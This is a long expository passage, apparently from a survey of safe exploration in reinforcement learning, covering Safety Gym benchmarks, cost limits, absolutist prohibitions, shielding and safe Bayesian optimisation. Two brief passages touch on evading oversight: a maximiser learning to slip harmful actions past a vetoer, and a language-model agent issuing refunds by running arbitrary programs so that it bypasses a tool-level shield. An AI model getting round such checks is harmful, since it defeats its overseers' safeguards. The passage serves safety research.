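In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) tested both approaches on harder problems and came to the opposite conclusion. Their Safety Gym has three simulated robots: Point, which slides on a flat surface; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot must reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a target. The obstacles include forbidden zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The simulator rearranges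 the layout at the start of every episode, so a robot can't memorise a safe route.

A robot incurs a cost of 1 for each time step in which it does something unsafe. Episodes last 1,000 steps, with a cost limit of 25. There are 18 environments with constraints, half of them densely packed with obstacles. Ray and colleagues trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, running each algorithm three times in each environment.

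Ray and colleagues compared five algorithms: PPO and TRPO, two standard learning methods that ignore cost; versions of both with a Lagrangian penalty; and CPO. They measured the final policy's reward and cost, along with the cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. Unlike a test of the final policy, the cost rate counts every accident the robot had while learning.

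The table gives averages over the 18 environments, scaled so that ordinary PPO scores 1 on each measure.

| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

CPO exceeded the limit in nearly all the environments, while the Lagrangian methods roughly stayed within it. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO and suggest that the earlier tests were too easy to expose them. I find the reversal more credible because Achiam, who led the work on CPO, helped report it. But the comparison was somewhat unfair to CPO, which ran without the safety margin it had in 2017. The researchers also tuned the settings by hand and warn that none of the results show an algorithm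 at its best.

The Lagrangian methods also earned much less reward than ordinary PPO. On Doggo, PPO with a Lagrangian earned no reward on average, and TRPO with one earned about 5% of what ordinary PPO did. The robot was capable of the tasks, since ordinary PPO learned to walk and complete them. With the constraint added, the robots were safe mainly because they achieved almost nothing. Results were better on Point, where TRPO with a Lagrangian earned 57% of PPO's reward.

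The cost rate is a better measure than the final cost alone, but it can still hide high costs early in training. A robot exactly at its limit throughout training has a cost rate of 0.025, or 250,000 unsafe steps over 10 million steps. Adding the 1,800 excess units from the earlier example raises the rate only to 0.0252. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a long run can average away early harm, and that the measure doesn't distinguish steady costs from widely varying ones.

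Ray and colleagues also point out that algorithms such as PPO and TRPO discard each batch of experience after learning from it, so the algorithms must keep having accidents to keep learning about them. Better tuning would not remove this limit, so the researchers recommend methods that remember past experience or build a model of the world.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a cost. The easier version of the goal task includes a vase, but the designers attached no cost to hitting it, so these collisions don't count against the robot's safety record. Critics of constrained learning argue that it merely moves the difficulty from writing a good reward function to writing a good cost function. Ray and colleagues reply that an algorithm can learn costs from human judgments, just as it can learn rewards. They add that a rule against striking people applies to nearly every task, so designers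 could reuse it, whereas a reward for assembling one product is little help with another. This is a reasonable case for keeping costs separate from rewards, though it doesn't help with dangers nobody has thought of.

### Later benchmarks and results

Safety Gym became a standard test. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 papers from a search that ended in November 2023 and lists the Safety Gym paper as one of two representative works on unsafe exploration. Several later benchmarks build on Safety Gym, including *GUARD* (2023).

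*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct successor to Safety Gym. It adds more robots, tasks with only camera images as input, and tasks for several agents at once. The paper compares 16 algorithms in 54 environments. On six tasks with a speed limit, PPO with a Lagrangian had 98% fewer speed-limit violations than ordinary PPO but earned 45% less reward.

Navigating among obstacles was harder. PPO with a Lagrangian exceeded the limit on 6 of 20 such tasks, while TRPO with a Lagrangian and CPO each exceeded it on 12. So Lagrangian methods did not consistently beat CPO, although they had in 2019.

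CPO's results also depend on the software. On the task in which Car presses buttons, its cost was 3.65 times the limit with the code that OpenAI released alongside Safety Gym, and 1.75 times the limit with Ji and colleagues' own code. The newer code gave lower costs on all four navigation tasks in that comparison, though it also gave less reward. CPO's poor results in 2019 may therefore have been partly due to its implementation.

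Ji and colleagues also found that, during training, PPO with a Lagrangian swung further above and below the limit than CPO did, even though its final policies met the limit more often. A designer who trains in a simulator can ignore the swings and take the better final policy, but on a real robot the swings above the limit would be accidents.

One remedy is to adjust λ with a PID controller, which engineers have long used in thermostats and motors. The ordinary update responds only to accumulated excess. A PID controller also responds to the current excess and how quickly it is growing, so the fine can rise before much harm has built up. In Ji and colleagues' tests, this version earned similar rewards with fewer episodes far above the limit. It still cannot respond until the cost starts rising.

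According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), many benchmark studies report nothing about training and compare algorithms only by the reward and cost of the final policy. This is the wrong test for safe exploration, because two algorithms can produce the same policy after very different numbers of accidents.

In 2026, Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER more strictly by recording the largest cost at any point in training. They compared it with three other methods on five simulated tasks, including some from Safety Gym, and gave every method the same cautious starting policy. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five tasks. Its reward also roughly matched or exceeded that of every other method that stayed within the limit.

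A real remote-controlled car then learned to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five separate runs, it roughly doubled the reward of its starting policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout. That is much closer to safe exploration than anything in the 2019 experiments. The improvement, like that of SPiDR in 2025, depends on prior knowledge. Safety Gym's learners started with no prior knowledge, including of what was dangerous.

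### What an average limit allows

All these results concern a limit on average cost, which lets good episodes make up for very bad ones. In Safety Gym, a robot that clips an obstacle for 25 steps in every episode just meets the limit. A robot that incurs no cost for 39 episodes and spends all 1,000 steps of the fortieth in a forbidden zone also just meets it, since 1,000/40 = 25.

A cost limit can still permit severe accidents even when they are assigned higher costs. If a dent costs 1 and a death costs 25,000, a limit of 25 permits one death in every 1,000 episodes, provided that nothing else goes wrong. Ray and colleagues defend cost limits by arguing that there is usually a point beyond which further reductions no longer make a system meaningfully safer. This may be true of dents, but it is much harder to accept for deaths, especially when the people at risk did not choose the limit.

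A Lagrangian method would also handle such deaths badly, because it estimates danger only from recorded accidents. If one episode in 1,000 is fatal, about 97% of 30-episode batches contain no death. Each of those batches has an average cost of 0 and lowers λ by 0.02 × 25 = 0.5, until λ reaches 0. By the time of the first death, there is probably no penalty. That death then raises the batch's average cost to about 833 and λ to about 16.

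Ray and colleagues mention three other kinds of limit. One is a chance limit, which caps the probability that an episode's total cost reaches some threshold. If the designers allow at most a 1% chance of a total of 100 or more, the robot with one terrible episode in 40 fails, because its chance is 2.5%. But a chance limit doesn't depend on how far an episode goes over the threshold, so a robot whose rare bad episodes cost 1,000 can pass as easily as one whose bad episodes cost 100.

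A limit on conditional value at risk accounts for severity by averaging cost over only the worst episodes. For the robot with one terrible episode in 40, half of the worst 5% of episodes have a cost of 1,000 and the other half have a cost of zero, so the average is 500. The robot with a constant cost of 25 still scores 25. Such limits keep the better 95% of episodes from diluting the bad ones, but they still average within the worst 5%. If the terrible episode came once in a million, it would add only 0.02 to the score. The learner would also need a huge number of episodes to estimate such a small risk from experience.

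Finally, designers can limit the expected cost in every state separately. With a limit of 0.025 per step, the total cost of a 1,000-step episode still cannot average more than 25, but the robot can no longer offset a high expected cost in a dangerous place with low ones in safe places. Small risks at each step still add up, though, as they did for the robot beside the staircase.

Setting the limit to zero removes even that risk, but the robot can obey such a limit only if something identifies dangerous actions before it tries them. A shield can do this by checking each action in advance, and some robots use learned models to certify where it is safe to go. SOOPER's guarantee instead covers expected cost over an episode, and Wendl and colleagues leave limits on particular states to future work.

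### Forbidding acts instead of pricing them

A cost limit formally puts safety ahead of reward, because no amount of reward makes a policy acceptable if its expected cost exceeds d. Lagrangian training, however, multiplies the cost by λ and subtracts it from the reward, so an agent will cause harm whenever the reward for doing so exceeds the weighted cost. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, argues that an AI system should refuse to perform some acts however much value it expects them to produce.

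His case for this begins with an AI system that calculates that killing millions of people would be for the best. The system could be right, but its goals are far more likely to be wrong, so a ban on such acts should improve its behaviour.

The same reasoning applies to exploration. A ban would stop an agent from trying catastrophic actions even once, and the agent would lose very little, since those actions are extremely unlikely to be the best available. This argument is persuasive for acts that people can describe in advance, such as mass killing. It is less helpful when the agent doesn't know that an action, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, belongs in the forbidden class.

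One objection is that every action carries some risk. Driving to the supermarket might kill someone, so a ban on any risk of killing would forbid it, along with nearly everything else. But banning only actions that are certain to kill would permit Russian roulette.

Barrington responds by having the agent calculate how seriously each action is expected to violate its duties, then round the result to the nearest multiple of some number. The agent compares actions by their ordinary value only if their rounded results tie. If one death counts as 1 and the agent rounds to the nearest 0.01, any action with less than 0.005 expected deaths rounds to zero, so driving is permissible. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people remains forbidden because it amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, whereas a rule that ignored small probabilities would allow it.

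Rounding creates a new problem when an agent acts many times. A 0.4% chance of killing someone rounds to zero, but an agent that takes 500 actions with that risk has an 87% chance of killing at least one person. Barrington recognises this and suggests rounding more finely as the agent uses up risk. With that change, the prohibition works much like a lifetime cost limit with a very small d. It then differs from ordinary constrained learning mainly in how small the limit is and in requiring the agent to respect it from the first action.

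He also discusses a stranger consequence. In his example, Ronnie is aiming a revolver at Amber, and exactly one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, pulling the trigger kills Amber, but not pulling it leads to many other deaths. Otherwise, pulling the trigger only frightens her and not pulling it harms nobody. If Ronnie knew whether the next chamber was loaded, he would have a duty not to shoot in the first case and no reason to shoot in the second. But if he doesn't know, and a 1% risk of killing rounds to zero, the deaths he might prevent can justify pulling the trigger.

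Barrington argues that this is rational by an absolutist's standards, but it is awkward for a learning agent. Ronnie expects a better outcome if he never checks the chamber, so the rule can give an agent a reason not to find out how dangerous an action is.

Barrington suggests training an absolutist system by punishing it for the risks it takes as well as the results. If a painkiller has a 50% chance of killing the patient, the system should lose reward for prescribing it even when the patient recovers. Another option is to build the system from two parts, a maximiser that proposes actions and a vetoer that blocks those with unacceptable risk. He expects the maximiser to learn not to propose actions that the vetoer will block. It might also learn to propose harmful actions that the vetoer fails to detect.

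Both designs need an estimate of each action's risk. Barrington notes that a system in training normally learns about risk from how often bad outcomes occur, so it would have to learn those probabilities before anyone could train it to respect them. It would have to learn the risks of the acts he most wants to forbid without ever trying those acts.

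## Shielded learning, which blocks unsafe actions before they happen

A shield can keep a learning agent from causing any harm, starting with its first action, if someone can describe the danger in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to build a shield automatically. Engineers specify only what must never happen and how the environment can behave, and a program calculates which actions to block. With the robot helicopter's hard-coded override, engineers had to work out for themselves when it should step in.

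### From a safety rule to a shield

"Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding" uses a hot-water tank as its running example. A learner controls the inflow valve and tries to save energy, but nobody knows exactly how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

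Engineers begin by writing these rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. G means "at every moment" and X means "at the next moment", which here is one second later. The overflow rule is G(level < 100), and the rule for opening the valve is

G((closed ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

In words, if the valve is closed now and open a second from now, it must also be open for the two seconds after that. The method accepts only rules that, if broken, are broken at a definite moment, such as "The tank must never overflow." It excludes "The tank must eventually be full" because there is never a moment at which that rule has definitely failed.

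Next, the engineers build a coarse model of everything the tank might do in one second. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out whether the valve is open or closed. The model contains no probabilities, and it leaves out energy use, which the learner can explore freely.

The program then treats control of the tank as a game between two players. The controller chooses the valve setting, and an opponent chooses any change in the water level that the model allows. The controller wins if it never breaks a rule. A controller that can win whatever the opponent does is also safe when these changes happen by chance.

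The program solves the game by working backwards from the failures. Suppose that, in a simplified version of the tank, the level must stay at or below 99 litres, an open valve adds 2 litres a second, and nothing flows out.

| Seconds the valve must still stay open | Highest safe level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99 litres |
| 1 | 97 litres |
| 2 | 95 litres |
| 3 (about to open) | 93 litres |

With one second to go, a tank at 98 litres will reach 100, so the program marks that state as lost. With two seconds to go, a tank at 96 litres will reach the state just marked, so the program marks that one too. It carries on until it finds no more lost states. The shield then permits an action only if none of its possible results is a lost state. It must therefore forbid opening the valve above 93 litres, since 93 + 3 × 2 = 99. (A tank at 95 litres with the valve closed is not lost, because the controller can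 leave the valve closed.)

A safeguard that checked only one second ahead would let the learner open the valve at 97 litres, because the level would reach only 99 in that time. But the valve would have to stay open for two more seconds, and the level would reach 103.

The full example works the same way at the bottom of the tank. Once the valve closes, it must stay closed for three seconds, and 3 litres may flow out in that time. The shield therefore keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres. The full game has 602 states, and the program computed the shield in less than a second.

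### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions at each step, and the learner picks one. At 95 litres with the valve closed, the list would contain only "keep closed".

A post-posed shield acts after the learner has chosen an action. It lets safe actions through unchanged and replaces unsafe ones. The shield also works with a policy that has finished training, and the learner doesn't have to be designed to work with a shield. The learner can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield then selects the highest-ranked safe one.

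A post-posed shield replaces the learner's unsafe choices, so its designers have to decide how to reward those choices. They can penalize an unsafe choice, which teaches the learner something about the danger without anyone suffering the consequences. Or they can give the unsafe choice the reward that the replacement earned, but then the learner has no reason to avoid that choice. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may contain unsafe actions either way, so the shield has to stay on after training.

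### What the guarantee depends on

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded learner obeys the rules at every step, during training and afterwards, as long as the system starts in a state where obeying them is still possible and the real environment does only what the model allows. This guarantee is much stronger than a limit on average cost. It holds for any learning algorithm because the proof doesn't depend on how the learner chooses actions.

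They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and all observations so far, the action would create a risk of breaking a rule and no later choice could remove that risk.

The guarantee therefore depends on the model being conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real environment can do, and possibly more. Suppose that the true inflow in the simplified tank is 3 litres a second instead of the modelled 2. Opening the valve at 93 litres now brings the level to 93 + 3 × 3 = 102, and the tank overflows even though the shield worked as designed.

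If the designers had assumed 3 litres a second and the truth was 2, the shield would have forbidden opening above 90 litres, and they would have lost the use of 3 litres of the tank's capacity. When in doubt, overestimating what the environment can do is better than underestimating it, but a designer who overestimates everywhere may produce a shield that permits hardly anything.

The shield has to work only where the model is right, so the construction also counts any departure from the model as a win for the controller. After a departure, the shield no longer has to block anything. Engineers would do better to treat the departure as an alarm and hand control to a simple backup.

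### The 2017 experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four simulated settings. They plotted rewards instead of counting violations, so readers can tell whether the learners broke the rules but not how often.

In two small grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting the walls. One grid also had bombs, where the robot could stay for at most two steps in a row, and the other had a moving opponent. Only the unshielded robots received penalties for breaking the rules. The shielded robots also tended to learn faster, partly because they could learn about several actions at once whenever the shield rejected a choice. In the grid with bombs, an unshielded robot with a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the best score.

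A simulated car learning to drive around a block never crashed when it had a shield. It also learned faster than it did without one, when it was still crashing into walls at the end of training.

In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, but was not allowed to surface without a diver on board while it still had plenty of oxygen. With a shield, the submarine never broke these rules and scored about the same as it did without one. In the water tank task, all the learners found the best policy, but those with a shield found it much sooner.

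So safety did not slow learning in any of the four settings, whereas the constrained robots in the Safety Gym experiments achieved very little. The comparison favors shields, however, because their designers supplied information about where the danger was. The grid-world shields used an exact model. The *Seaquest* shield used the simulator's internal state, while the learner had only the screen image, and a real submarine would have to rely on its sensors.

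### Shields that allow some risk

A shield of this kind blocks every action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. On a road with other drivers, it would probably keep the car parked. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore replaced the worst-case opponent with one whose behaviour is random, with probabilities estimated from observation. For each action, a program calculates the risk of a violation over the next few steps, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows an action if

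δ × risk of the action ≤ risk of the safest action

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.5, the agent may take up to twice the smallest available risk. When the safest action has a risk of 1%, the shield allows actions of up to 2%, but when the safest has a risk of 30%, it allows up to 60%. The agent always has at least one permitted action, though that action may be very dangerous.

Jansen and colleagues tested such a shield in the arcade game *Pac-Man*, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The shield looked ten steps ahead. The table covers 300 training games in each maze.

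| Maze | Ghosts | Games won without shield | Games won with shield | Average score without shield | Average score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

The scores improved in every maze, but with three ghosts, Pac-Man was still caught before collecting every dot in 93% of games, and with four in practically all of them. The shield kept him alive longer, but ghosts could surround him over more than ten steps, and the shield detected the danger too late for him to escape. In a simulated warehouse, where the learner drove a forklift among other forklifts, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16% to 71%.

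Even with a perfect model and an unlimited horizon, this kind of shield does not limit total risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent must take a 10% risk of disaster at the end of its task and can take an optional 10% risk at each of two earlier steps. Suppose its designers will accept a total risk of 20%. Taking one optional risk brings the total to 1 − 0.9² = 19%, which is within the limit, but taking both brings it to 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. At each earlier step, the shield compares a risk of 19% with the safest option's 10%. With δ at 0.5, it allows the optional risk both times.

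Heck and colleagues prove that no shield, even one that keeps a running total of the risk, can always keep that total within a limit and also leave every safe policy alone. Imagine that a coin toss sends an agent to one of two rooms, each with a harmless button and a fatal one, and that the limit is a 50% chance of death. A policy that presses the fatal button in only one room is within the limit, but one that presses it in both is not. When the agent reaches for the fatal button in one room, the shield can't determine what it would have done in the other. The shield may therefore interfere with an acceptable policy if it blocks the agent, or allow an unacceptable one if it doesn't.

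Heck and colleagues' shield gives up some freedom by allowing only the safest actions at first. After each episode, it rechecks the choices it blocked and permits them in future if the worst policy it would then allow is still within the risk limit. In their model, this kept the total risk within the limit and was far more permissive than the other safe shields they tested, but the shield may need a large record of past choices before it becomes permissive.

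Another approach makes risky actions rarer instead of forbidding them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) multiplies the probability of each action by the estimated chance that it is safe, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The robot beside the staircase moved left with probability 2.5% per step. If the robot estimated from its sensors that moving left had a 10% chance of being safe and every other move 100%, that probability would fall to about 0.26%. The chance of a fall within 100 steps would drop from 92% to about 23%, which is still far too high for a robot that cannot survive a fall. The method can also look several steps ahead, but *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) notes that this may be cumbersome to specify exactly.

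### Computing the shield during operation

Calculating the risk of every action in every state takes a long time, about six hours for the largest *Pac-Man* shield. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) points out that many agents don't have to decide anything most of the time. A robot in a corridor, for example, has no decision to make until it reaches the next junction. While the robot travels, an online shield checks only the situations that could arise at that junction.

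They tested the idea in a two-player version of *Snake*, in which each player steers a growing line around a maze and loses by hitting something. The program always finished within a second when looking up to 17 steps ahead. A learner whose shield looked 15 steps ahead never lost a training game to a collision. After training, it won about 96% of its games with the shield on, compared with 54% for a learner that had trained and played without one.

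In return for speed, online shields give up a guaranteed maximum computing time, so the agent must be able to wait safely if an answer is late, just as it must when it stops to ask a human. They also check only a limited number of steps ahead, so they can let the agent into a position from which every route is dangerous. Checking further ahead reduces this risk, but computing time grows exponentially with the number of steps.

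The 2022 follow-up, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* by Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, tested whether an agent that learns behind a shield becomes safe itself. The researchers trained agents to play *Snake* aggressively, with or without a shield, and then had each play 1,000 games unshielded. The agent trained without a shield won 870 games, while the one trained with a shield won 698. In most of the experiments, agents trained with shields also had more collisions once the shield was removed.

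Penalizing the learner for every blocked action raised wins somewhat, to 776 with a strict shield and 741 with a lenient one. With a shield on during play, all four agents won between 906 and 925 games. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after deployment. An agent that has never hit anything may not have learned to avoid collisions, so if its shield fails after training, it could be more dangerous than an agent trained without one.

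### Who supplies the knowledge

The main objection to shielding is that someone must already know which states are unsafe and how the environment can reach them. People who know that much may have already solved the hard part of safe exploration.

Alshiekh and colleagues accept that this is the main drawback of their method but argue that it is unavoidable. If an action is safe in some states and unsafe in others, a learner cannot know when it is allowed without information that distinguishes those states. Lehman's argument that an agent needs a model, labelled examples or an overseer leads to the same conclusion.

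The reply is right, but the tank example shows that people can need to know fairly little. The engineers needed upper and lower limits on two flows and could leave the heater's energy use to the learner. A simulator good enough for training would have had to model both the flows and the energy use. Shielding is a good choice when the dangers are simple and the task is complicated, but it doesn't protect against dangers the designers overlooked, such as electrical outlets in the case of a cleaning robot.

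Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, argue that existing shields take too much human work. They have users list unsafe actions, along with actions that can't be part of a good solution, and let the learner generalise from an incomplete list. This requires no model of the environment. But they limit their analysis to environments without randomness, and they acknowledge that users must still supply fundamental safety information. In the tank example, the user would have to list "opening the valve above 93 litres" as unsafe, and would need at least a mental model of the tank to arrive at 93.

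Other researchers try to get the missing knowledge from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses records of earlier operation or a simulator to estimate a range for each probability, then builds a shield that is safe across the whole range. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers a proof that its shielded agents are safe, but concedes that, like most shielding methods, it makes the strong assumption that the safety-relevant behaviour of the environment is known.

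The range matters because a finite record can understate the risk. If a robot has crossed a wet floor 100 times without slipping, the best single estimate of its risk is zero, but a true risk of 3% would produce such a record about one time in twenty. A shield built on that estimate would treat the floor as perfectly safe. A shield built on ranges is safe on the real system with high confidence, both during and after learning, and becomes less restrictive with more data. If the records come from real machines, though, someone has already taken the risk of collecting them.

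*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further by updating the shield and the policy together while the agent explores. Designers must still list every state and the states that can follow it, so only the probabilities are unknown. For the staircase robot, they would have to specify that moving left can lead to a fall, but not how often it does.

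*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) covers machines whose behaviour depends on something the agent can't observe directly. Its shield infers this hidden factor from recent experience and becomes stricter when its predictions are uncertain. In simulated tests outside the training conditions, it consistently had fewer violations than the comparison methods and performed about as well on the task. The paper proves a limit only on the average rate of penalties for unsafe behaviour, so this shield no longer guarantees that violations will never happen. It also needs past data, and its designers have not yet tested it on physical robots.

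### Shields for language-model agents

A language-model agent carries out tasks by calling tools, such as programs that look up a customer's account or issue a refund. Its designers can write rules for these calls much as they would for a valve. For example, a shop might require the agent to confirm a customer's identity before refunding anything.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which translates such rules into formal logic and enforces them as the model generates its output, blocking forbidden calls before they are sent. In tests on several benchmarks with models of different sizes, agents followed the rules 100% of the time and caused no harm by the benchmarks' measures. They completed at least as many tasks as agents with other safeguards.

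*MENTOR* (2026) describes a shield for agents that must follow a procedural manual. The shield checks the order of the agent's calls and the values in them. It blocks calls that violate the manual and advises the agent on what to do next. The advice should help with a common problem with simple filters, where an agent may get stuck after its action is blocked.

A perfect score is less surprising here than it would be for a robot, because a shield can check a rule about the order of an agent's calls against a record of those calls, without predicting how the world will respond. The tank's shield needed information about how fast water flows in, but a shield that requires an identity check before a refund needs none about customers.

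The rules are the weaker part. The Agent-C paper reports that language models can translate a policy from ordinary English into formal rules, which saves work, but if the translation is wrong, the shield enforces the wrong rule. The rules also cover only the calls that someone thought to restrict. If the shop's agent can also run arbitrary programs, it may be able to issue a refund without calling the refund tool, and a shield that checks only that tool would not stop it.

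## Robots that explore only where a model certifies safety

A shield can block only the dangers that someone has described in advance. A robot needs less advance description if it starts from a setting that its engineers know to be safe and gradually tries settings further from it, using each measurement to decide what it may try next. The engineers still have to assume something about how quickly safety can decline as the setting changes. Otherwise, they couldn't use a measurement at one speed, for example, to judge whether a slightly higher speed is safe.

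### Working outwards from a safe start

SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues published in 2015, is the usual starting point for work of this kind. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, set out the problem it solves. An engineer wants the best setting x for a machine, but can judge a setting only by trying it and taking a noisy measurement of its performance, f(x). Every setting the machine tries must have an f(x) of at least h, the safety threshold. The engineer supplies some safe starting settings and a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how steeply f can change:

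|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Take a delivery robot that is learning how fast it can round a corner, with a safety margin that must not fall below zero. At 1.0 metre per second the margin is 0.6, and the engineers are sure that it falls by at most 2 for each extra metre per second. At a higher speed v, the margin is therefore at least

0.6 − 2(v − 1.0)

The worst-case margin reaches zero at 1.3 metres per second, so the robot may try any speed up to 1.3. It tries 1.3 and measures an actual margin of 0.4. Repeating the calculation from this new point raises the limit to 1.3 + 0.4/2 = 1.5.

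Suppose the margin really shrinks by 1 for each extra metre per second from there, and reaches zero at 1.7. A trial at 1.5 gives a margin of 0.2 and certifies 1.6, and a trial at 1.6 gives 0.1 and certifies 1.65. Each step is half as long as the last, so the robot approaches 1.7 without passing it. This robot can find its limit without falling, unlike the ε-greedy robot on the landing.

Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate μ and a standard deviation σ for every setting, including untried ones. The standard deviation is small near past trials and grows with distance from them. SafeOpt treats μ − βσ as the lowest plausible value and μ + βσ as the highest, where β sets the degree of caution. It certifies a new setting if, for some setting x that it has already certified,

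lower bound at x − L × distance to the new setting ≥ h

If the lower bound at 1.3 metres per second were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the robot could go only up to 1.45.

SafeOpt then considers only the certified settings that might be the best or where a good result would enlarge the safe set. It tries the one with the widest gap between its bounds. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) criticises this rule for expanding the safe set in every direction, including directions already known to be worse. The delivery robot, for example, would spend some trials finding out how slowly it can safely go.

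If the assumptions hold, SafeOpt avoids every unsafe setting with a probability chosen in advance, and finds the best setting it can safely reach. But engineers seldom know L. If the tyres lose grip suddenly and the margin falls by 5 for each metre per second above 1.3, the margin at 1.5 is 0.4 − 5 × 0.2 = −0.6, so the robot skids at a speed SafeOpt has certified. If the engineers had assumed L was 5 from the start, the first trials could have gone no faster than 1.12 metres per second.

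Some later versions drop L, the explicit limit on steepness. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) tuned flight controllers using only the bounds from the statistical model. Such methods still largely assume a limit implicitly, because many common Gaussian processes already imply one with high probability, as *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) notes.

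### A larger region gives better data

SafeOpt can jump to any setting it has certified, but a moving robot has to pass through the places in between. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) point out in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* that a safe place is useful to a robot only if the robot can reach it and leave it safely. The robot therefore needs to certify its movements as well as its destinations.

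Yang and colleagues restrict exploration to what they call a feasible zone, a set of pairs of states and actions. A pair belongs to the zone only if every outcome that the current model allows is safe and leaves the robot with another action in the zone. A robot that stays in the zone can therefore keep choosing safe actions indefinitely. The zone is smaller when the model is vague, because a vague model allows many outcomes for each pair and a single bad one excludes the pair.

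The model in turn depends on the zone, since the robot can collect data only where it may safely go. Yang and colleagues' algorithm alternates between updating the zone and updating the model. It finds the largest zone that the model permits, tries everything in it, and replaces each range of predicted outcomes with the observed outcome. It also deletes predictions outside the zone that would require a steeper change than L allows. The more precise model permits a larger zone, which gives more data, and the process repeats until neither the zone nor the model changes, which Yang and colleagues call an equilibrium.

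The same feedback can leave a robot stuck near where it started. In one simulated task, the algorithm controlled a point that moves along a line and changes speed when pushed. The true limit on steepness was 1.73, and Yang and colleagues tried several larger, more cautious values.

| Assumed limit on steepness | Share of the largest possible zone found |
|---|---|
| 1.73 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 1.08% |
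| 2.50 | 0.84% |

Overestimating the limit by 16% left the robot with about 1% of the space it could have used. Its starting knowledge mattered just as much. When Yang and colleagues removed a small region where the model was exactly right from the start, the algorithm found 0.04% of the zone.

With the better settings, the algorithm broke no constraints in any of three simulated tasks. It found 96% of the possible zone for a simple vehicle steering around an obstacle, but only 52% for a pendulum. The rest of the pendulum's zone may have been impossible to certify from inside, or the algorithm may have missed it, since perfect pruning of the model is computationally intractable and the algorithm only approximates it.

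Yang and colleagues suggest that engineers who don't know the limit start with a high guess and lower it until the zone grows to a reasonable size, without going below the true value. This is risky because an engineer who doesn't know the true value can't tell when the guess has fallen below it, and the first sign may be an accident. Measuring slopes in existing data helps, but data from gentle driving can't rule out a sudden loss of grip at higher speeds.

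### One policy that must be safe in every sampled model

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to whole policies. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws a number of complete models at random from a Gaussian process, each a different guess about how the machine responds to every action. Before each episode it solves

maximise J_r(π) under the average model

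subject to J_c(π) ≤ d − Δ under every sampled model

and J_u(π) ≥ e under the average model

J_r and J_c are the expected reward and cost of the policy π, and d is the cost limit, as in constrained learning. Δ is a safety allowance. J_u is the model's total uncertainty along the policy's expected route, and e is the least uncertainty the designers will accept.

The second line differs from ordinary domain randomisation, which limits only the average cost over many simulators and so can accept a policy that skids at every corner on the most slippery floor. SBSRL would reject that policy because a policy must meet the limit in each sampled model.

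The third line makes the robot explore. If the most rewarding safe policy already passes through places the model predicts poorly, the robot follows it. Otherwise it has to choose a safe policy from which it will learn more. After each episode, SBSRL uses the new data to narrow its confidence bounds and trims the sampled models to fit inside them. The models' predictions then differ less, so less conservative policies pass the safety test. Once the model's predictions are no longer uncertain enough under any safe policy to satisfy the third line, exploration ends and the robot keeps the most rewarding safe policy.

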